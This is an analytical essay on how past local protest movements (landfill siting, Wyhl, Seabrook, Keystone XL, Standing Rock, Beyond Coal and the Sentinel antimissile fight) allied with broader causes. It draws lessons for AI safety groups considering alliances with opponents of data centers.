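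Some of the burden probably fell on poorer places. If companies could not open new landfills, they had to bury any remaining waste in the old ones, and the 1987 study had found commercial facilities concentrated near Black and Hispanic residents. Companies looking for new sites also had a reason to avoid neighborhoods that would fight. Cerrell Associates, a consulting firm that studied sites for waste-burning power plants in California, called public opposition the most formidable obstacle. Its report became notorious for advising against sites near middle- and upper-income neighborhoods, where the firm expected more resistance.

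Some waste went abroad. In 1988 the crew of a cargo ship, the Khian Sea, left thousands of tons of incinerator ash from Philadelphia on a beach in Haiti, and the following year governments agreed on a treaty to control the waste trade. One shipment is little evidence of how much waste companies exported overall, and Brook criticizes Szasz for leaving exports out. Without that total, nobody can tell how much of any decline at home was a real reduction.

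Blocking data centers could put similar pressure on AI companies by making computing power scarcer. But companies would be happy to produce no toxic waste, whereas AI companies want as much computing power as they can get. An AI company that learned to use it more efficiently might train a more capable model with what it saved.

### Wyhl and the German Greens

The West German movement against nuclear power began with winegrowers on the Upper Rhine. In September 1972, activists in Freiburg circulated a flyer against a reactor planned for nearby Breisach. The reactor would have released 155,000 cubic meters of steam a day. Within the month, rural chapters of the conservative CDU party were complaining about the steam too, the historian Stephen Milder recounts in *Today the Fish, Tomorrow Us*.

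On February 18, 1975, about 300 people, mostly middle-aged farmers and vintners, walked onto the building site of a reactor outside the West German village of Wyhl. Within an hour they had stopped every machine. In Milder's account for the Environment & Society Portal, the occupation followed four years of practice. People from the region had held a mass protest against a reactor at Fessenheim in France in 1971, squatted for a week at a Swiss reactor site in 1973, and occupied the site of a lead-processing plant in Alsace in 1974. During those years, farmers had come to know scientists from Freiburg, and Germans had worked with French neighbors across the Rhine.

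The occupation grew to tens of thousands of people and lasted ten months, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. Protesters ran a "popular university" on the site that offered more than sixty courses, lectures and discussions, and they also invited supporters of nuclear power to speak. The title of a 1976 collection of residents' accounts translates as "No nuclear power plant in Wyhl or anywhere else". The utility never built the reactor.

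In *Greening Democracy*, Milder argues that the conduct of officials turned a worry about vines into a demand that applied anywhere. Fears about particular reactors became a widespread movement, in his account, only after the government had backed nuclear energy without making concessions. The article *Between Grassroots Protest and Green Politics* traces the same change at Wyhl, where local people who thought officials had behaved improperly began to connect their livelihoods with democracy. Unlike a vintner's complaint about steam, a complaint about officials who would not listen could apply in any town with a reactor plan.

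Resentment of politicians who do not listen is also common in the data center disputes. AI safety groups could plausibly build on this resentment, because they too object that a few companies are making decisions for everyone. Demanding a public say over AI would still be weaker than demanding a pause, since the public might choose to continue developing it.

Visitors came to Wyhl from across western Europe and went home determined to repeat the occupation, but they found that difficult without the years of preparation that had gone into it. The police had also learned from Wyhl, and attempts to occupy reactor sites at Brokdorf and Grohnde in northern Germany became violent clashes with them.

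The movement also entered party politics. Activists founded the Greens as a national party at Karlsruhe in 1980. The party made little impression in that year's federal election, as the IWW notes, but entered parliament in 1983. Protests like the one at Wyhl had helped the party by bringing together conservatives, farmers and left-wing students who would not otherwise have met. These protests were only one source of its support, since peace campaigners also joined in large numbers. The Greens entered the national government in 1998, and their coalition passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002.

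The phase-out nearly failed in 2010, when Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives. The government reversed itself only after the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, and Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Fukushima, 36 years after the farmers' occupation, probably determined the timing of the decision, but it doesn't seem to explain the decision by itself, because most governments with reactors kept them running after the same accident. *Germany's nuclear endgame* (Hockenos, 2011) credits the decision to the lasting strength of the anti-nuclear movement. That strength helps explain why Merkel thought voters would punish her for keeping the reactors running.

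French citizens took part in the same Rhine protests, but France went on to get most of its electricity from nuclear power. Its government was more centralized than Germany's, and its electoral system gave small parties little chance of winning seats, while Germany's gave seats to any party with 5% of the vote. British and American elections are closer to France's, so campaigners there cannot count on having their own party to press their demands.

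### The Clamshell Alliance at Seabrook

In 1972 the Public Service Company of New Hampshire applied to build two reactors on the coast at Seabrook for less than $1 billion. It expected to finish the first in 1979 and the second in 1981 (Wisniewski 2026, *What building and running a nuclear plant looks like*). The federal government issued a construction permit in 1976 over local towns' objections. That July a Seabrook citizens' group and 14 others formed the Clamshell Alliance (The Harvard Crimson, *Civil Disobedience at Seabrook*).

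The Clamshell Alliance occupied the site without violence, in growing numbers. Police arrested 18 people on August 1, 1976, and 180 three weeks later. On April 30, 1977, about 2,000 people walked onto the site, and police arrested more than 1,400. The protesters refused bail together, and hundreds stayed in National Guard armories for almost two weeks, which brought them national attention. Groups modeled on the alliance soon appeared from Maine to California, according to *Clamshell Alliance*, a former member's account published by NH Radical History.

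The alliance planned a larger occupation for June 24, 1978. By then its members were arguing about whether cutting a fence counted as violence. The state's attorney general, Thomas Rath, offered through the press to let them hold a legal rally on the site if they called off the occupation. Cindy Girvani Leerer, a member from the New Hampshire coast, describes what followed in the Clamshell Alliance's *The Grapes of Rath*. The coordinating committee consulted the local groups and refused the offer. Then news reports of a coming invasion by violent outsiders frightened the neighbors, and all but one of the local landowners withdrew the land where protesters were to gather. The committee then accepted Rath's offer without fully consulting the groups.

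About 18,000 people attended the peaceful rally, which was the largest against nuclear power in the United States until then. But many activists felt betrayed. In 1979 a faction left to form the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, whose members used bolt cutters and grappling hooks on the fences. The police responded with force, and the public sided more with the state than it had in 1977.

Leerer traces the split to a contradiction in the alliance's founding statement, which committed members both to occupying the site and to the right of citizens to decide the future of their own communities. These commitments were compatible only while the local community wanted an occupation. When it no longer did, members from elsewhere had to choose between occupying the site and respecting the community's decision. An AI safety group allied with a town could face a similar choice if the residents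 decided to accept a settlement.

The alliance made every decision by consensus, which made the choice harder. Consensus had helped build solidarity in the armories, but it gave members no way to settle a deep disagreement. Gary Downey's *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* found that members' view of themselves as egalitarian shaped both their original strategy and their later attempts to change it.

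One Seabrook reactor opened in 1990. The company cancelled the other and went bankrupt. The alliance gradually dissolved, although a website and some veterans remain. *Clamshell Alliance returns to the barricades* (Detmold, 2026) reports that about three dozen activists from the region protested outside a nuclear power conference in Lowell, Massachusetts, on September 30, 2026. *New England states put aside differences to talk nuclear strategy* (Rains, 2026) reports that all six New England governors now support new nuclear power. The alliance had wanted to end nuclear development throughout New England, but neither the organization nor that demand has lasted as a political force there.

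Its members can point instead to the other planned reactors, most of which utilities cancelled. The Boston Globe's *Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated* (2017) credits the backlash that Seabrook helped start with a significant part in these cancellations, but the timing suggests a smaller one. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1975, the year before the alliance formed, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 then made reactors harder to finance and license.

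Protest and cost were partly connected. Hugh Gallen won the governorship of New Hampshire in 1978 largely by opposing higher electricity rates to pay for Seabrook, and in 1979 the state barred utilities from charging customers for unfinished plants, which forced the company to borrow more heavily. Clamshell members also campaigned on these charges, but this received much less publicity than the occupations. The argument about bills may have hurt the project more than the mass arrests did, because it reached people who would never have joined an occupation.

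### Why the other movements lasted

A general demand was not enough to make a movement last. The Clamshell Alliance had one from the start, since its founding statement covered reactors across New England, not only Seabrook, and by implication those in the rest of the country. But it had no routine work like that of Gibbs's clearinghouse, which helped one town after another and could continue after any single dispute ended. The alliance did run education and legislative campaigns, but its members' hopes centered on the next occupation. They had little else to keep them together once they could no longer agree to hold one.

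The lasting movements also had institutions that kept working when protest declined. Superfund required officials to deal with old dumps even when no one was protesting. The Greens needed votes every four years and could bargain over nuclear power whenever they joined a government. Churches and civil rights organizations helped sustain the environmental justice movement, since they had members and premises long before the Warren County protests and did not depend on winning there.

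Accidents and costs gave all of these campaigns opportunities they had not created. The Three Mile Island accident happened just as the Clamshell Alliance was splitting, and the dissidents used it to call for another occupation. By the time of the Fukushima accident, German opponents of nuclear power had a party in parliament and had already written one phase-out law. The extinction warning of September 2026 gave AI safety groups a similar opportunity, but most of the people who then signed up to PauseAI UK did not join its November march. An alliance would help these groups more if it left them with local branches, trained organizers or a law on AI models than if it produced one larger march.

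## How climate groups allied with pipeline opponents

Climate campaigners in North America started with a global danger and, after losing in Congress in 2010, looked for allies among people whose land a pipeline would cross. The farmers of Wyhl and the families of Love Canal had moved in the opposite direction, from a local concern to a general demand. An AI safety group that approaches a town facing a data center would be doing what the climate campaigners did, so its closest precedent is the campaign against the Keystone XL oil pipeline.

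### The climate bill that failed in 2010

Under cap and trade, a government sets a ceiling on total emissions, lowers it over time and lets companies trade permits to emit. In 2007 large companies and environmental organizations launched the U.S. Climate Action Partnership to get such a law through Congress. Members paid $100,000 a year and negotiated a detailed blueprint for the law. The House passed a cap-and-trade bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on one, and its Democratic leader gave up the effort in July 2010.

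The political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, blamed much of the bill's failure on its lack of an organized base outside Washington. Insiders negotiated the legislation while pollsters and advertisers tried to build general public support for it. One campaign spent about $50 million on advertising and reportedly sent 200 organizers to 28 states, but it promised better jobs and less pollution without explaining what the bill would do for a family. Opponents told families that the bill would raise their energy costs by up to $3,100 a year. In a May 2009 poll, only 24% of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

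Skocpol compared this effort with the campaign for President Obama's health care bill, which the same Congress passed. Unions and community groups had built a national network for that campaign, Health Care for America Now, and each steering committee member had to commit two staffers and about half a million dollars in resources. When the health bill nearly failed in early 2010, local groups in the network pressed House Democrats to finish it. The climate bill had no similar network behind it when it stalled a few months later.

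Some writers disputed this diagnosis. Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* calls the partnership with business the biggest reason the House passed a bill at all. Michael Levi, in *Can the Keystone XL Coalition Stop Climate Change*, doubted that any coalition could have succeeded with a polarized Congress and a disastrous economy. Skocpol also stresses how far the Republican Party had moved to the right. A local network might have kept the votes of some Democrats from coal states, but it would probably not have won the Republican votes the bill also needed.

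She recommended a network connecting Washington with states and towns, and a law that offered households something concrete, such as a share of the money from selling permits. She warned against abandoning legislation for purely local organizing. By the time she published this, many campaigners had already turned to pipelines. Bill McKibben, a writer who founded the climate group 350.org, also thought the bill might have passed if the Washington groups could have called on a real grassroots movement, according to The Tyee (2013).

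Pipelines appealed to these campaigners as a target because they gave people a reason to act. "Try going door to door campaigning on carbon pricing," a campaigner in British Columbia told George Hoberg, a policy scholar who examines the alliance in *How the battles over oil sands pipelines have transformed climate politics* (Hoberg 2019). Mike Tidwell, who ran a climate group in the Chesapeake region, said in Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013) that he had found people rarely organize for something they support and usually act to block something they dislike.

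AI safety groups face much the same problem, since a treaty on training AI models is as hard to rally people around as a carbon price.

### Thirteen years of Keystone XL

In 2008 the Canadian company TransCanada sought approval for Keystone XL, a pipeline that would have carried up to 830,000 barrels of oil a day from Alberta toward refineries on the Gulf Coast. Much of this oil would have come from the oil sands, where separating heavy oil from sand takes more energy than ordinary drilling. Because the pipeline crossed the border, it needed a presidential permit. Campaigners who had failed to win 60 senators now had to persuade only the president to refuse the permit.

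Landowners had their own reasons to object. In 2010 a pipeline spill near Michigan's Kalamazoo River became the most expensive inland oil spill in American history. Sue Kelso of Oklahoma told Inside Climate News in 2012 that she feared Keystone XL would ruin the water. She went to court to stop TransCanada from running the line across her family's farm through eminent domain, the legal power to take private property for public use. Scores of other landowners fought the company.

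The organizer Jane Kleeb founded Bold Nebraska in 2010. The group brought farmers and ranchers together over property rights and the pipeline's threat to the Ogallala Aquifer, which supplies much of Nebraska's water. Members did not have to accept climate science. Ranchers and members of Native American tribes along the route had a long history of conflict over land and water, but they later formed the Cowboy Indian Alliance to protect both. In April 2014, the alliance set up tipis on the National Mall in Washington.

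The climate campaigners focused on President Obama. In August 2011 police arrested McKibben and more than 1,200 supporters during protests in Washington, and three months later over 10,000 people encircled the White House, The Tyee reports. Days afterward the State Department postponed its decision to study other routes through Nebraska. Both partners contributed to the delay, since the protests made approval politically damaging for Obama and Nebraska's objections gave the government an official reason to wait.

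Nebraska's Republican governor, Dave Heineman, had opposed the route because it crossed the Sandhills, a region of grass-covered dunes above the aquifer. In January 2013, he approved a new route that TransCanada had drawn to avoid the region. The alliance survived the change because the new route crossed other farms, and many of their owners still refused to sell. If the company had paid those landowners enough, the climate campaigners might have lost their local partners.

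The protests kept growing. Policy Options' *How Bill McKibben changed environmental politics and took on the oil patch* (2013) estimates that 30,000 people attended a February 2013 rally in Washington, while McKibben (2013) counted 40,000 and called it the biggest climate rally in American history. Obama rejected the pipeline in November 2015.

President Trump approved Keystone XL in 2017. A federal judge in Montana halted the work the following year because of faults in the environmental review, so Trump issued a new permit in 2019 and construction began. President Biden revoked that permit on January 20, 2021, his first day in office, and the company, by then called TC Energy, cancelled the project that year. The company lost billions, according to the Arizona Daily Star. The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026) reports that Alberta's government had also invested $1.5 billion.

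Even this victory may be partly reversible. In April 2026 Trump granted a permit for a new line that would reuse Keystone XL pipe in Canada and take a different American route to Wyoming (Blum, *Frankenpipelines*, 2026). It would carry at least 450,000 barrels a day. On December 3, 2026, Trump declared that Keystone XL itself "will now be completed", but the Associated Press (*Fact Focus*, 2026) considers it unlikely that anyone will build it as first planned. The new line's Canadian developer does not expect to make a final investment decision until 2027.

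Climate groups and local opponents of Keystone XL didn't have to agree on why they opposed the pipeline, because they could all demand that the president refuse its permit. In *On pipelines and wind farms*, Ken Paulman accepted Levi's observation that opponents in Nebraska and Washington had different reasons for fighting it. AI safety groups have no equivalent permit to oppose. A county can reject a data center, but it cannot decide whether companies should train more capable models, and no president has to sign a permit for each model.

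### Standing Rock and Beyond Coal

The Dakota Access Pipeline runs from North Dakota to Illinois. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe opposed its crossing beneath Lake Oahe, a reservoir on the Missouri River, because a leak could contaminate the tribe's water and construction threatened sacred sites. Protest camps began in April 2016 and grew to thousands of people, with support from climate groups. In December 2016 the Army Corps of Engineers declined to approve the crossing. Trump took office the following month and ordered a faster review. The Corps then approved the crossing, and oil was flowing by June 2017.

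Hoberg's account of what makes opponents powerful helps explain the different result. They do best when an official body can veto the project, when it needs a new route, when it threatens something specific that local people value, and when the people who profit live far from those at risk. Opponents at Standing Rock faced a serious local threat and distant beneficiaries, but they had a much weaker veto. Dakota Access did not cross an international border, so its developer needed no presidential permit and had built most of the line before the largest crowds arrived. Opponents of Keystone XL had delayed that pipeline before construction could begin in earnest.

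In 2020 a federal court ordered Dakota Access to shut down while the government corrected its environmental review, but an appeals court stayed the order, as the Center on Global Energy Policy recounts. Blum reports that the pipeline's developer and the Canadian company Enbridge now want to use its spare capacity to carry another 250,000 barrels of Canadian oil a day, mostly by connecting existing lines. An industry analyst told Blum that companies face less resistance "when there's already pipe in the ground". That reasoning applies to both this plan and the partial revival of Keystone XL. AI companies could similarly expand the data centers they already own.

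The Sierra Club's Beyond Coal campaign fought proposals for coal-fired power plants across the country, then tried to close existing plants as well, with a goal of retiring about a third of them by 2020. Because the campaign was national, it could continue after a loss in one town, and each local win counted toward its goal. The Sierra Club was also well suited to this work because it had professional offices as well as members in many states and localities, the kind of structure that Skocpol thought the push for the climate bill had lacked.

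Local and global aims aligned unusually well in these disputes, because closing a coal plant stopped both the pollution that damaged its neighbors' lungs and the emissions that warmed the climate. Hoberg, citing research by Andrew Cheon and Johannes Urpelainen, reports that opposition to coal contributed to the cancellation of 132 proposed plants by 2010. Between 2005 and 2017, coal use for electricity in the United States fell by 40%, which cut carbon dioxide emissions by 600 million tonnes. Cheap gas from fracking was the largest cause, but campaigners were making coal plants riskier investments at the same time, so the two causes probably reinforced each other.

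Beyond Coal is an attractive model for an alliance against data centers because it gave scattered disputes a shared national goal. But a utility could replace a coal plant with gas and emit less carbon for the same electricity, while an AI company that gives up one data center still wants the computing power. A data center's noise and water use are also weak evidence of whether the models inside it are dangerous.

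### How much carbon the pipeline would have added

In June 2013 Obama said he would approve Keystone XL only if it did not significantly worsen carbon pollution. Whether it met that condition depended on what oil companies would do without the pipeline.

The State Department reasoned that companies would develop the oil sands anyway and send the oil to market by rail or other pipelines. In its 2014 review of the application, the department estimated that producing, moving and burning the oil would emit 147 to 168 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, according to *A new analysis of Keystone XL pipeline* (2014). But it assumed that refineries would otherwise use the same amount of other crude oil. On that assumption, the pipeline would add only the difference in emissions between the two oils, which The Week's *Study* gives as 1.3 to 27.4 million tonnes a year.

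Erickson and Lazarus (2014), in *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets*, challenged that assumption with a simple supply-and-demand model. If the pipeline let companies produce more oil, the extra supply would slightly lower the world price, and people would burn more. They estimated that each additional barrel from the oil sands would raise world consumption by 0.6 barrels, as Scientific American's *Keystone XL Would Increase Greenhouse Gas Pollution* explains. Only the other 0.4 barrels would replace oil from elsewhere.

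A rough calculation with the State Department's upper figures shows how much this matters. The pipeline's oil would emit 168 million tonnes a year, and the same quantity of the other crude about 141 million. If every barrel replaces another, the increase is

168 − 141 = 27 million tonnes.

If each barrel replaces only 0.4 of another, it is

168 − (0.4 × 141) ≈ 112 million tonnes.

That is close to Erickson and Lazarus's upper limit of 110 million tonnes. Their lower limit was zero, which assumed companies would have produced just as much oil without the pipeline. Headlines about a climate effect four times larger were based on comparing only the upper limits. In their reply to critics, Lazarus and Erickson (2014) acknowledged deep uncertainty and said the result depended on how much production the pipeline added.

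Inside Climate News' *Keystone Could Add 400% More CO2 Than State Dept Estimated* reports that the State Department had known about an earlier version of this work and dismissed it in a footnote. The dismissal was hard to justify, since even a modest increase in production would make the department's emissions estimate too low. But the model did not show how large the increase would be.

Later events gave each side some support. Lincoln Daily News' *Keystone's death bolsters 'keep carbon in the ground' camp* reports that Shell cancelled an 80,000-barrel-a-day oil sands project in October 2015, citing a lack of transport. World oil prices had also fallen steeply, which was reason enough to cancel an expensive project. More generally, Hoberg writes that full pipelines lowered producers' profits and left them less to invest, because they had to use costlier trains and accept lower prices. The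 discount averaged $19 a barrel from 2010 to mid-2014 and reached $46 in October 2018.

Canada's energy regulator forecast in 2016 that a pipeline shortage would hold back oil sands production by 2025. Hoberg estimates the avoided emissions at about 10 million tonnes a year, compared with the 67 million the oil sands emitted in 2014. The estimate covers the whole shortage, only part of which came from Keystone XL, and assumes the shortage would last. Canada's government later bought the Trans Mountain pipeline, which the campaigners also opposed, and completed its expansion in 2024. The campaign seems to have slowed oil sands growth but not stopped it.

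### What climate groups gained besides a cancelled pipeline

Hoberg thinks the campaign should also be judged by whether it pushed governments toward stronger climate policy, and his best evidence comes from Alberta. Sixteen days after Obama's rejection, Premier Rachel Notley announced a carbon price, an end to coal power by 2030 and a limit of 100 million tonnes a year on oil sands emissions. She called the rejection "a kick in the teeth" and said the province had to do better. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had argued that stronger climate policy would help Canada win approval for its pipelines, and in 2016 he announced a minimum national carbon price.

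These governments wanted pipelines and believed they had to make concessions to get them, so climate groups could turn opposition to a project into rules that applied everywhere. A government eager for data centers might similarly accept rules on AI models if it thought they would calm the opposition. That would work only if the opponents cared about the models, because such rules would give residents worried about their wells no reason to stop objecting.

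The bargain also shows how allies' interests can diverge. Four oil companies had negotiated the emissions limit with a group of environmental leaders, who apparently agreed in return to stop opposing new pipelines. The limit was nearly 50% above 2014 emissions, so the industry could keep growing, and it did nothing for landowners who feared a spill. Alberta's next government repealed the province's carbon tax on consumers in 2019, and Canada ended the national one in 2025.

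In the United States, the campaign trained people and helped establish new organizations. In Grist's *Beyond baby steps*, McKibben replied to Skocpol that the movement had organized the largest civil disobedience action in 30 years and that students on 210 campuses were pressing their colleges to sell fossil fuel investments. Waging Nonviolence's *How Defeating Keystone XL Built a Bolder, Savvier Climate Movement* (2021) credits the fight with developing tactics for later campaigns. Both assessments come from people sympathetic to the movement, but its rallies and student groups did grow.

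It is less clear whether this larger movement helped pass climate laws. Levi warned in 2011 that the American system makes it easier to block things than to change them, and that the Keystone coalition could not assemble the 60 Senate votes a major climate law would need. The coalition never won a carbon cap. In 2022 Congress passed a large climate law through a budget procedure that required only a simple majority, but it subsidized clean energy and set no limit on emissions. The movement's growth may have helped make climate a priority for Democrats, but its influence is hard to separate from that of worsening weather, cheaper solar power and many other lobbying efforts.

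### Local opposition to wind and solar

Climate groups need a great deal of clean energy to be built, so an alliance that strengthened local vetoes could hurt them later. A rural county that learned to stop a pipeline could use the same methods against a wind farm. Levi warned in 2011 that the tactics used against Keystone XL were as likely to slow clean energy as dirty fuels.

Local opposition to renewable energy is now widespread. By the end of 2025, state and local governments in 48 states had adopted 888 restrictions, 865 of them local, according to *New Sabin Center Reports Find Widespread Restrictions and Misinformation* (Campiz-Challe, 2026), an announcement from Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law. Wind power was the most frequent target. The center also found 567 projects that had met significant local opposition. Developers had cancelled about 40% of them,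 though not always because of the opposition. An earlier announcement from the Sabin Center (2025) reported that 30% or more of large wind and solar projects were cancelled during siting between 2018 and 2023, largely because of community opposition and local rules.

The center's earlier counts were much lower, but the increase since then exaggerates how fast restrictions have spread. MIT's *Mapping Resistance* (2023) lists 228 local and 9 state restrictions as of May 2023. A year later the center counted 395, according to The Manila Times (2024), but governments had adopted only 55 of them since the previous edition. Most of the increase of about 160 must therefore have come from older restrictions or a change in what the center counted. Sabin Center's *Opposition to Renewable Energy Facilities in the United States* (2026) also significantly expands on the previous editions, so any increase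 in its total over theirs would reflect both new laws and better searching.

The pipeline campaigns could plausibly have contributed to opposition to clean energy projects. The Center on Global Energy Policy points out that lawyers who challenged pipelines over flawed environmental reviews developed arguments that opponents of a solar farm can also use. Climate groups had also spent years telling rural people that they should be able to refuse an energy company. Hoberg concludes that strengthening local groups' power to block infrastructure creates a risk for clean energy.

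Still, the restrictions seem to have mostly local origins. According to JD Supra, the Sabin Center's list goes back to 1995, well before anyone proposed Keystone XL. Nearly all of the restrictions are local, and counties could zone land long before climate groups became interested in pipelines. A presidential decision stopped Keystone XL, and no county could copy that. The restrictions also cover almost the whole country, including places far from any contested pipeline. Bold Nebraska even promoted renewable energy in its campaign, and in 2013 its supporters built a barn with solar panels in the pipeline's path.

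Local opposition to wind and solar also has explanations that don't involve climate groups. The Sabin Center attributes much of it to misinformation, although the center also defends renewable projects and so has an interest in that explanation. Paulman argued in 2011 that developers of any kind of project risk opposition when they ignore affected landowners. Wind and solar companies were also proposing projects in many more places, which gave more counties a reason to write rules. Counts of restrictions alone cannot separate the effect of the pipeline campaigns from the effect of this growth. A better test of Levi's warning would check whether counties where climate groups fought pipelines later restricted wind and solar more than similar counties without such campaigns.

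AI safety groups that want a pause have little to build, so stronger local vetoes would hurt them less than they could hurt climate groups. Some of their possible partners have more to lose, because environmental organizations that oppose data centers often want new wind farms, solar farms and power lines, which many of the same rural counties will have to approve.

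## How suburban protest helped scientists oppose an antimissile system

The scientists who campaigned against Sentinel, an American antimissile system of the late 1960s, had already failed to stop it from inside the White House. Like today's AI safety groups, they feared a worldwide catastrophe, and they had little public support until people with a local grievance joined them. Climate groups sought local allies after a defeat in Congress, but these scientists gained theirs largely because the Army decided to put nuclear missiles in the suburbs.

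### Why scientists opposed Sentinel

An antiballistic missile (ABM) system tries to destroy enemy missiles in flight. The Sentinel system would have tracked them by radar and fired nuclear-armed interceptors. One interceptor, Spartan, would explode above the atmosphere, and its range was long enough for a single base to protect parts of several states. Sprint, a smaller and faster missile, would intercept any missiles that got past Spartan, but it had to be based near the place it defended. In September 1967 the government told the Army to build the system at 17 locations, mainly to protect cities from missiles that China might have in the 1970s, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1969* (1973).

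Arms-control scientists thought the system would not work and would speed up the arms race, as the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel explain in *Advising or Legitimizing* (1974). Even China could probably get missiles through by releasing decoys, balloons and strips of metal to confuse the radar. The Soviet Union would also have a reason to build more missiles, because a shield around American cities would weaken its ability to retaliate. The United States was already developing missiles with several warheads each to overwhelm any Soviet antimissile system, though the larger of the two such systems it thought the Soviets were building turned out to be a defense against aircraft.

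In 1967 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, who also opposed deployment, brought every former presidential science adviser and every past head of Pentagon research to meet President Johnson. They all advised against an ABM system, and only John Foster, the current head of Pentagon research, did not. Johnson approved Sentinel anyway, under pressure from the military, congressional committees and Richard Nixon, who was preparing to run for president. Time's *The ABM*, from early 1969, repeated the joke that Sentinel was a defense against Republicans. When he announced Sentinel, McNamara warned that pressure would grow to expand this "light" system into a heavy one aimed at the Soviet Union.

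Some of the advisers then went public. Hans Bethe, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, and Richard Garwin, a government adviser on weapons, criticized Sentinel in Scientific American in March 1968. Von Hippel and Kurokawa, in *Citizen Scientist*, recall that the article had a great effect on physicists, especially younger ones. It had less effect on everyone else. Activism against nuclear weapons had declined since the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. In June 1968 the Senate voted 52 to 34 against delaying funding for an ABM system by one year, according to Voteview, an archive of congressional votes.

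### The Army chooses its sites

In late 1968 the Army Corps of Engineers began drilling test holes at five possible antimissile sites around Chicago, one of them in the village of Westchester. A physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, a federal nuclear research center nearby, noticed the work and tipped off the Chicago press, according to *Sentinel in the Backyard* (Selk, 1969). David Inglis, a senior physicist at Argonne, gave residents a technical reason to worry when he argued in the Saturday Review that an interceptor might accidentally explode in the ground and devastate the surrounding area.

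Time reported that residents also disliked losing desirable land and feared that a missile base would make their town a target. On Bainbridge Island, near Seattle, more than 3,000 people reportedly signed a petition against a site. Thomas Pelly, their congressman, told a House committee that the island had no water to spare and that a Sentinel site would need 300 gallons a minute, mostly for cooling. Opponents of data centers often make the same complaint about water.

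The House Appropriations Committee's *Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System* (1969), a transcript of that briefing on January 15, shows that people's objections differed. Pelly supported Sentinel and only wanted the Army to put it elsewhere in the county, as did the county commissioners. Sidney Yates of Chicago had voted against the system, but said he would be much more inclined to support it if the sites were far from cities. The city council of Highland Park, Illinois, asked the Army to move the planned site at nearby Libertyville to a less populated area. A change of location would have met these NIMBY objections.

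Robert McClory, who represented Libertyville and supported Sentinel, said that about nine-tenths of the letters he received came from people who opposed the whole system or any ABM defense. People who write to Congress are not typical residents, and McClory added that many constituents had told him in person that they accepted the site. But his mail suggests that opponents of the system quickly saw the site as an opportunity. Southwick reported in *City Council Endorses Resolution Condemning Sentinel Missile Plan* that the City Council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, condemned Sentinel itself, with support from professors at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

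The scientists' warning about an accidental nuclear explosion was their most effective local message and also their most disputed. The Pentagon called the chance "essentially nil", and even Bethe told Time that Sentinel's safety did not trouble him. Roman Pucinski, a Chicago congressman who supported the system, accused the Argonne scientists of a double standard because they had often assured their own neighbors that nuclear work was safe. McClory complained of leaflets in his district warning that children would burn to death. Bethe could oppose Sentinel without endorsing these warnings because he based his case on its poor performance and the arms race.

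### From a school hall to the Senate

The Army planned its first Sentinel base for the Boston area, with the missiles in the suburb of Reading. A review of newspapers in September 1968 and of letters to Congress in January 1969 found no organized opposition there. On January 29, the Corps of Engineers held a public meeting at Reading's high school on the effects of construction. According to an Army historian (Lang 2015, *SMDC History*), 1,800 people came despite heavy snow, many from other towns and states. Opponents arrived two hours early and set up tables with leaflets and petitions. A general and his colleagues talked for three hours about utilities, housing and schools, while the audience shouted, jeered and asked about accidental explosions.

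The meeting gave the scientists an opening in Washington. George Rathjens attended it, and immediately afterward he, Jerome Wiesner and Richard Goodwin urged Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts to join the opposition. All three men had worked for President Kennedy, Wiesner as his science adviser. Senator Kennedy wrote to the new secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, questioning the system's value and the safety of putting it in populated areas. On February 6, eight days after the meeting, the Pentagon halted all land purchases and construction until it completed a review.

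On March 14, President Nixon announced a modified system called Safeguard. It was meant mainly to protect American missile bases instead of cities, and its first two sites would be at Air Force bases in North Dakota and Montana. Primack and von Hippel regard it as basically the Johnson system under another name, and call the change of sites an obvious response to suburban opposition.

Six days after Nixon's announcement, the Federation of American Scientists said in *New FAS Statement Opposing ABM* (1969) that it would continue to oppose the system. Hollander's *Law Professor Criticizes ABM* reports that in May, Wiesner and the Harvard law professor Abram Chayes published a 300-page study concluding that there was no need to deploy either Sentinel or Safeguard at that time. Several former presidential advisers testified against deployment before a Senate subcommittee. A Pentagon official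 named the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky as an outside expert he had talked to about the system. Two days later, Panofsky told the subcommittee that they had met by chance at an airport and talked for about half an hour, and that he thought the decision unwise.

By late June the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved Safeguard by only 10 votes to 7. Canada's ambassador reported that the dissenters planned a minority report, and that most commentators could not remember an earlier one against a major defense system (University of Toronto Libraries, *30 June 1969*). On August 6 the full Senate split 50–50 on an amendment from Margaret Chase Smith of Maine that would have stopped money for Safeguard but allowed research on other ABM systems. Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* explained that a tied amendment fails, so this one had already lost when Vice President Spiro Agnew voted against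 it. An amendment to allow research but bar deployment then failed 51 to 49, according to Voteview.

### How much the suburbs contributed

Several accounts credit the protests with stopping Sentinel. The Harvard Crimson's *Sentinel*, a student newspaper article, attributed the February halt to protest from communities and Congress. The Army's own history says the new administration reassessed the system because of opposition and changes in the threat. But Nixon had ordered a review of nuclear strategy when he took office on January 20, nine days before the meeting in Reading, so the meeting cannot have caused the review. The earlier protests around Chicago and Seattle could have influenced it, and the Reading meeting probably affected the decision to stop building before the review was finished.

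The move away from cities is the clearest result of local protest, because the Pentagon began looking for remote sites as soon as it stopped work. But Nixon also had a strategic reason for the move. He believed that trying to defend the whole population against a Soviet attack would start an arms race the United States could not win, which was close to the scientists' argument. Protecting missile bases was less provocative, and the bases were already remote.

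Local protest explains less of the August 1969 vote. By then the Army no longer planned to put its first missiles near Boston, Chicago or Seattle, yet half the Senate opposed the system. In 1968, 34 senators had voted for a delay, but the comparison is rough because 14 senators did not vote that year, an election took place between the two votes, and the amendments were different. Still, the opposition clearly did not disappear when the sites moved. In August 1970, 47 senators voted to remove money for additional Safeguard sites, according to Voteview.

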